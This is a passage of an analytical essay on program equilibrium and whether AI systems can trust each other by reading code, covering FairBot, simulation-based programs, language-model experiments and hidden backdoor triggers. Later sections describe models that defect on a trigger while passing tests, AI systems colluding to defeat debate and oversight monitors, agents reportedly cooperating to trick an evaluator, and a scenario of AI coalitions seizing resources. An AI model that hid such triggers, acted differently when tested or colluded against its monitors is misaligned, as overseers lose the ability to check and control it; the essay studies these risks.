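2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of C.
3. If C has a proof, both copies cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both copies cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so we have now proved Ψ.
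4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 tells us that both copies cooperate.

The proof system can carry out all four steps, so they form a proof of C that the two copies can find. This proof uses the self-referring sentence instead of the endless chain.

Real programs can't search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that the argument still works if each copy considers only proofs of up to k characters, as long as k is large enough. If k is too small for either copy to find a proof, both defect.

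Searching every possible text in alphabetical order would be far too slow, since 100 different characters can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. But as Critch and colleagues point out, the order of the search doesn't matter, and two programs that try the right proof first could finish in a fraction of a second.

FairBot has to analyze the other program's code much more deeply than CliqueBot does, because it must prove what that program will do. This lets it cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system.

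FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when defecting would have given it 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot has to search for this second proof in a stronger system. FairBot, for instance, defects against a program that always defects only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. The original system can't prove that this search will fail without proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do.

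### The trusting program that defects

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with a program that seems more cooperative. This program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates. But two copies of it defect against each other if their search for a proof is long enough. The four steps also work with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists.

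Few people expect these results. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of a match between two copies of FairBot. After discussing it in small groups for around five minutes, about 95 percent thought the search for a proof would fail and the program would defect.

Even specialists can mispredict what these programs will do. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". In an exercise they labelled easy, they wrote that this program and one that always cooperates would both cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the first program actually defects. If it could prove that it would defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", because an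 if-statement is true whenever its condition is false. It would then defect. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it defects, and so it does.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. In the proof system Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping these words turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. A computer has checked the proof of this result.

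They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. Two of the match results depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, but when they assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 percent of populations still reached full cooperation.

If a program's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove that it will cooperate, FairBot defects, even if the program would have cooperated. An honest seller who obfuscates their model to protect trade secrets could therefore lose the deal.

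The proof doesn't have to guarantee cooperation, though. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. With q = 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. But this still requires a proof, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything useful about a large neural network's output may be impossible.

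### Simulating the other program

A program can avoid proofs by running the other program and copying its choice. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a small change. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

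Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. The buyer's program draws a random number and, based on the result, simulates the seller's program. The simulated seller in turn simulates the buyer, and this second simulation falls in the 10 percent of cases where the program cooperates outright. The simulated seller copies that choice, the buyer's program copies the simulated seller, and the buyer pays. The seller's program runs in a similar way and delivers. A chain has nine simulations on average, and the probability of needing 100 or more is about 1 in 38,000. Every chain ends in cooperation, so both players always get 3.

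If the seller submits a program that always defects, the buyer's program still pays 10 percent of the time. The seller then averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points, less than half of what cooperation would bring. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either. A seller who cooperates with probability q averages

1.4 + 2.5q − 0.9q²,

which is highest when q = 1 and the seller gets 3.

This program only has to run the code it receives, not analyze it, so it can play against a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also treats two programs alike if they behave alike. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the program can cooperate with others that rely on proofs, so the players don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

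With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, for example, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it runs fewer rounds. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that exact matching can.

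### Language models as authors and readers

Researchers had mostly studied these programs in theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read and write them. They took 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public code library and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 87.6 percent of the programs correctly. Comments and strategy names might have given the answer away, so the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names, and o4-mini then scored 88.0 percent. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell to 84.2 percent, or about 38 mistakes. Accuracy fell further for some weaker models. The smallest version of Qwen 2.5 they tested, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 75.1 to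 65.6 percent even when it reasoned step by step. Programs that make random choices were harder for all the models to classify.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But renaming variables leaves a program's structure intact, so the test is only weak evidence about how well models can read cryptographically obfuscated code. The question also covered only one opponent, so a model would be marked correct for answering "cooperative" about a program that cooperates with that opponent but defects on a secret signal.

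Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches each model could read the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some models to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The models told to deceive wrote the most programs that tried to exploit an opponent, and only they often used feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

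The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simpler programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the other player's past moves. Each match had ten rounds, so the players could reward and punish each other without reading code. The experiment shows that language models can write cooperative programs, but not that reading code caused the cooperation.

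The researchers also simulated which kinds of model would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both honest and deceptive models could persist. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, models that simply maximised their score displaced both.

### The code that runs and what it reveals

Matching, proof and simulation all depend on the other player running the code they showed. If a seller shows FairBot but runs a program that always defects, the buyer's FairBot pays and gets 0, while the seller gets 5. A proof of inference can show that a particular model made a decision, but it can't ensure that the decision is carried out. For example, an employee could cancel a shipment after the program chooses to deliver.

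The code also has to include everything that affects the decision. Cooper and colleagues suggest that when language models play such games, the programs could be prompts that humans write and the models interpret. Two copies of the same model may behave differently if their owners give them different private instructions, so comparing their weights isn't enough.

The agent reading the code must also be able to get the information it needs from it. CliqueBot only has to recognise its own text, but FairBot needs a proof of what the other program will do, and Oesterheld's program needs a simulation that matches the real game. Matching the real game is easy in theory, because the simulated program receives exactly the same input as the real one, so it has no way to distinguish the two situations. In practice, the seller's model may receive messages during the deal that the buyer never simulated.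 If one of them contains a hidden trigger, the model can defect even though it cooperated in every simulation.

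## What hidden defection does to trust between AI systems

An AI system that cooperates because it has read the other side's code relies on that code to reveal any plan to defect. The theorems on hidden backdoors suggest an argument that this can't work:

1. Code gives its reader grounds for trust only if the reader can use it to rule out defection.
2. Some makers can hide defection from every efficient reader.
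3. Reading code is therefore not enough for trust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise requires more certainty than most deals need, and the second doesn't account for what a reader can do about a model it can't verify.

### How much certainty a deal needs

Suppose a completed deal is worth 3 to the buyer, walking away is worth 1, and paying a seller who delivers nothing is worth 0. If the seller cheats with probability p, going ahead is worth 3(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 whenever p is below 2/3. So the buyer should go ahead even if the seller is somewhat more likely to cheat than to deliver.

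If betrayal costs the buyer 100, going ahead is worth

3(1 − p) − 100p,

which exceeds 1 only if p is below 2/103, or about 1.9 percent.

Even an imperfect inspection can bring the risk below that limit. Suppose one seller in ten has put a backdoor in its model. If the detector performed as well here as it did in Zeng and colleagues' tests, a model that passed would have about a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor, which is low enough for the expensive deal. If the backdoors are undetectable, the chance stays at 10 percent whatever efficient test the buyer runs. The buyer should then accept the cheap deal and refuse the expensive one, just as it would have without reading any code.

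### Sellers who are honest only because buyers can read

The one-in-ten figure rests on the assumption that most sellers have their own reasons to be honest. If they are honest only because buyers read their code, the ability to hide backdoors removes their reason to be honest.

In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program the other player submitted, rather than that player's code. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action it prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, played without reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

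The buyer's program can respond only to what it can detect, so if the seller switches to a defecting program that looks the same, the buyer still pays and the seller gets 5 instead of 3. The proof treats each player separately, so it applies even if only the seller can hide its defection. The seller then defects in every such equilibrium, and the buyer does better by not paying.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to a buyer who has every weight, because the honest and backdoored models are different files. But a buyer's program that runs efficiently is also an efficient inspector. If it paid noticeably more often after reading the honest model, its decisions would reveal the backdoor, which no efficient test can do when the backdoor is undetectable. A seller can therefore substitute the backdoored model with almost no risk of losing the payment. This requires that honest sellers ship the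 kind of model that the backdoored one imitates, and that the seller can get the trigger to its model during the deal.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated cases between these extremes. Each program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to its opponent being one with which it would cooperate. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. With α = 0.8 and information about how programs behave, no population cooperated at 47 percent transparency, and every population cooperated fully at 48 percent. With α = 0.5, 14 percent was enough, while α = 1 required complete transparency.

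A buyer who would lose 100 needs an α of about 0.98, so little can remain unknown. The exact thresholds depend on the eight simple programs in the simulation. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer to the open question about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

### Making the seller prove it

The second premise is about a buyer who has to judge a model from its code alone. The buyer can instead refuse any model unless the seller proves that it behaves well.

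A seller can't use obfuscation to fake such a proof. If a program has a trigger that makes it keep the payment without delivering, the statement "this program never keeps the payment without delivering" is false, and a sound proof system has no proofs of false statements. Obfuscation can stop a reader from finding a proof that exists, but the seller knows how it built the program, so it may be able to write the proof and give it to the buyer, who only has to check it.

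If proofs were easy to produce, a missing one would be a warning sign. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a classic result in economics called unravelling. When players can verifiably disclose information, they often act as though everyone had disclosed everything, because they draw conclusions from each other's silence. This can fail if disclosure takes significant resources, or if the others don't know whether a silent player was able to disclose.

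It is practical to prove how a short program will behave. For example, an escrow program might hold a buyer's payment, pay the seller if a signed receipt from the carrier arrives within 30 days, and otherwise refund the buyer. This program has only a few branches, so a proof can cover all of them.

Nobody has such proofs for large networks. Somebody would first have to define defection precisely for a model that can write anything. The proof would then have to cover every message the model might receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one, so the proof would need to use structure in the weights, most of which researchers can't yet explain. A short proof may not exist. An honest seller with a large network therefore fails the buyer's requirement just as a dishonest one does. The requirement protects the buyer from betrayal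 but also prevents most deals with honest sellers of large networks.

A partial solution is to let the network negotiate and have a short program control the money. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä discusses simple automatic mechanisms like this, which outsiders can understand even if they can't understand the agent that set them up, but doubts that they could represent most interesting contracts. A clever agent could also arrange the surroundings so that it can defect anyway. For example, if the escrow program pays when the carrier signs for a crate, a seller could fill the crate with sand and still be paid.

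### Matching, proof and simulation

A hidden trigger affects the three ways of cooperating by reading code differently.

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it is safe from a trigger added to the seller's copy, because the files no longer match however well the trigger is hidden. A backdoor can be undetectable if the model looks like a typical honest model, even though its file differs from the original. But matching gives no protection if the trigger was in the shared file from the start. If the seller made the model that both sides run, the files match, and the seller can use a key that only it has to make its own copy withhold the goods.

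FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate. A hidden trigger can't exploit it as long as the proof covers everything the other program may receive; the trigger can only prevent cooperation. The guarantee weakens if the other program's identity is uncertain. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof about each program it might be facing and cooperates if the programs with proofs are together likely enough. This version may therefore cooperate with an opponent for which it found no proof.

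Oesterheld's program, which simulates the other player and copies its move, is the most exposed to hidden defection. Simulation works partly because the simulated model can't tell it is being simulated. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which one player can send another $10, and the amount triples to $30 before it arrives. The second player may then send some back.

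Suppose the first player simulates the second and sends the money only if the simulated player returns $15. If the second player can't tell the simulation from the real game, it does best to return $15, because otherwise the first player won't send the money. But if the real game includes a signed message that the first player can't forge, the second player can use that message as a trigger, returning $15 in the simulation and keeping all $30 in the real game.

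Testing has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues point out that it can deter cheating only if the model can't distinguish test inputs from those in the real interaction.

### Refusing what nobody can read

A buyer who can't get a proof might refuse only models that are unusually hard to read, such as obfuscated ones. This defeats backdoors that depend on obfuscation, but not those hidden in random weights, because models with such backdoors look like ordinary networks.

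It also turns away honest sellers with something to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and either way the country has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. The first country won't guess which place to attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors could confirm that the second country's army is strong, but they would also learn where the vulnerable spot is, so the second country keeps them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory to satisfy a strong opponent, which then goes to war.

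DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only to programs with suitable commitments, such as a commitment not to exploit a weak point. They prove that such programs can reach any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to punish it. They present this as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. A hidden trigger would undermine the scheme, because a program could appear to be committed, learn the weak point, and then exploit it.

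A seller could also use the privacy-preserving techniques that Lawfare describes to run the buyer's inspection program on secret weights and prove that the result is correct. But the inspection would still miss the same backdoors.

### Building a successor together

Two AI systems that can't verify each other could build a third system together and let it act for both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the people who run the merged company may not serve its owners well. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems than for companies.

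The buyer's and seller's systems could agree on the successor's design and data, jointly generate the random numbers for its training, and watch each other build it. Then they would transfer the payment and the goods to its control. To discourage either side from withholding the payment or the goods, they could design the successor to work only for the buyer if the seller transfers nothing, and only for the seller if the buyer transfers nothing.

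This makes hidden triggers in the original models much less important, because those models no longer control the payment or the goods. But each side still has to check that the other hasn't put a trigger in the successor. That is easier than inspecting a finished model, since both sides see every step. The check may still fail if one side is much more capable and can choose training data whose effect the other doesn't notice. Either side could also keep resources or copies of itself outside the merger. Leskelä raises a similar concern that an agent that rebuilds itself to be readable may have secretly changed something in its surroundings first.

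Leskelä also considers a less drastic arrangement, in which several agents build a powerful arbitrator that only checks whether their commitments are sincere. If the builders are about equally capable, none of them can easily bias it. But more computing power may not be enough for the arbitrator to verify sincerity. People have far more neurons than the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302, and still can't fully explain its behaviour.

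The backdoor theorems give a stronger reason to doubt that an arbitrator could detect hidden defection by inspecting the weights. Being a billion times faster than the seller would offset only about 30 bits of a 128-bit key, and even an arbitrator with unlimited computing power would learn little about the planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues. An arbitrator would do better with evidence from outside the weights. Leskelä expects arbitrators to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

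Agents could also rely on chains of trust. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their shared history, so A and C can make agreements through B. But trust weakens with each link. If three links are each 95 percent reliable and fail independently, the chain is about 86 percent reliable. Shared components are also a poor reason for trust if whoever made them kept a backdoor key.

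### Checking which weights are running

Inspecting a model's weights is useless if a different model makes the decisions. Hardware attestation addresses this problem by having the processor compute a hash of the weights it has loaded and sign it with a key the manufacturer built in. The buyer hashes the file it inspected and compares the two values, which differ if the seller is running another model.

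The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the processor resists tampering. The signed statement also has to cover private instructions and any software that can overrule the model.

Attestation doesn't protect against a trigger in the weights, because the processor would only confirm that it is running the same backdoored file the buyer inspected. Attestation could help indirectly if it also covered the software that handles incoming messages, because the buyer could then limit what reaches the model. For example, the software might accept only orders in a fixed format with no free text. A password could still fit in an order number, so the buyer would have to choose those numbers itself.

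Verified training complements attestation because it can rule out many planted backdoors, though not bad behaviour that a model learns from the approved data. But the seller has to arrange it before training, so two finished AI systems meeting for the first time can't rely on it unless their developers already collected the evidence.

### Instalments, deposits and future business

The remaining substitutes don't depend on reading the model, so they work equally well against hidden and visible triggers.

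The simplest safeguard is to put less at risk. If the buyer splits the expensive deal into a hundred instalments and stops after the first missing delivery, it loses about 1 instead of 100 when the seller defects at the start. The risk of defection it can accept then rises from about 2 percent to 50 percent. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related idea called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each verifies the other's last step before taking the next. Disarmament is harder with models than with warheads, because a model can lose a visible ability to defect and keep a hidden one.

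A deposit makes cheating less profitable. The seller in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 instead of 3 by cheating, so it has no reason to cheat if it would forfeit a deposit of more than 2. If only half of all cheating is detected, the deposit has to be more than 4. Whoever holds the deposit only needs to see whether the goods arrived. But a seller might cheat in a way that looks like an accident, or stand to gain more than any deposit it could afford.

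The prospect of losing future business discourages a seller from cheating. Suppose there is always a 90 percent chance of another deal, and the buyer never cooperates again after being cheated. A seller who always delivers earns 3 points per deal, for an expected total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. One who cheats now gets 5 points, plus an expected 9 from later deals in which both defect, for a total of 14. Cheating would be the better choice only if a single betrayal brought more than 21 points.

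A model with a hidden trigger can be honest in every small transaction while its owner saves the key for one large enough to make defection worthwhile. Leskelä notes that if stakes rise over time, most agents will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A long record of honest small deals is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in a large one, especially if the winner could eliminate the other side and have no future dealings to worry about.

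Conitzer and Oesterheld also warn that cooperation that depends on repeated interaction can collapse suddenly. In experiments with players on a social network, a gradual change in conditions abruptly shrank the largest group able to sustain cooperation from all the players to none.

Institutions have to hold the deposits, certify the training and run the audits. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI systems will remain opaque, and that this shifts trust from the models to these institutions. Power also shifts to whoever controls verification. Technologically capable middle powers could certify AI commitments and mediate between great powers that can't verify each other's. An auditor who examines only the finished weights can miss the same backdoors as the buyer, so these institutions are most useful when they can watch the training or impose penalties.

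### Whether AI systems could verify each other

People disagree about whether advanced AI systems will overcome these problems. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* is optimistic about their abilities, arguing that if it is possible at all to give an AI chosen values, superintelligent systems should be able to work out how to do it for themselves. Each system could then write down its own values formally and share them, even if it started as an unreadable array of numbers.

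The question posed in the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* expresses the opposite view, comparing AI systems that read each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Running a copy of the other AI in a sealed environment wouldn't settle whether it can be trusted either, because AI systems would find it as hard as humans do to contain another AI safely.

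Wei Dai, who wrote *trade or merge?*, replied that self-improving AI systems will probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, partly because it makes coordination easier. Even without one, they could negotiate a compromise and build successors that pursue it. Another participant expected little coordination from roughly human-level AI systems, but better transparency and containment from vastly superhuman ones.

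Leskelä suggests that humans may be better at showing honesty than AI systems that developers trained separately by different methods, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups. But Leskelä also thinks that AI systems that could gain from trade would have a reason to redesign themselves to be readable. Early systems might then be poor at making credible commitments, while their successors are good at it.

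Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that even very capable AI systems may get into conflicts that leave them all worse off.

If their hardness assumptions hold, the cryptographic results show that intelligence doesn't help an efficient reader find an undetectable backdoor. This counts against one version of the optimistic view, that a sufficiently intelligent reader will see through any deception. A formal statement of values doesn't solve this by itself, because a dishonest system can publish a false one.

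The results are much less of an obstacle for an AI that cooperates with inspection. The theorems don't prevent an honest AI from building a simple representative that it can prove trustworthy, or from joining others in building a successor. But these readable systems must also be able to do the work that people and other AI systems need. If they are much less capable than opaque ones, honest parties will also use opaque systems, and a buyer who refuses to deal with opaque systems will lose most of its trading partners.

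### Collusion and threats

Sometimes people don't want AI systems to trust each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms, which may learn to keep prices high together even though customers need them to compete. Some AI safety methods also rely on rivalry. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and in oversight, one system checks another's work. These methods fail if the systems agree not to expose each other.

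Such an agreement is another prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping quiet is cooperation and reporting the partner is defection. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat how much AI systems can learn about each other as something developers should control. In their simulations, more transparency generally made cooperation easier, which in this case means collusion.

The same break-even calculation applies to collusion between AI systems. A system that gains 3 from successful collusion and 1 from behaving properly, and that loses 100 if its partner reports it, should refuse to collude once the chance of a report exceeds about 2 percent. If a developer gave one monitor in twenty a hidden condition for reporting collusion, and the other systems knew this but couldn't tell which monitors had it, they would do better by behaving properly than by colluding.

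The possibility of hidden defection discourages collusion only among AI systems that weigh their own gains and losses. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, with no apparent benefit to themselves. Agents that behave like this may collude even if they can't be sure their partners will too.

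Hidden defection may affect threats less than promises. A threat also needs to be credible, but Leskelä points out that its target has little reason to help verify it if doing so takes a lot of effort. Elaborate verification therefore favours cooperation over extortion. Threats that rely on simple automatic devices are an exception, because the target can easily understand how the device works.

The economist James Miller considers what happens if AI systems can read each other but humans can't read them. A coalition that plans to seize other parties' resources has to worry that its members will turn on each other afterwards, as happened in the French Revolution. AI systems that can't rule out such a betrayal have a reason not to join. If they can rule it out by reading each other, and humans still can't understand them, Miller thinks the result may be the worst case for humanity.

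An undetectable backdoor hides defection from human and AI inspectors alike. The risk of AI inspectors seeing more than human ones is greater with ordinary trained networks, whose plans have no cryptographic protection and may be readable to a capable AI long before they are readable to people.
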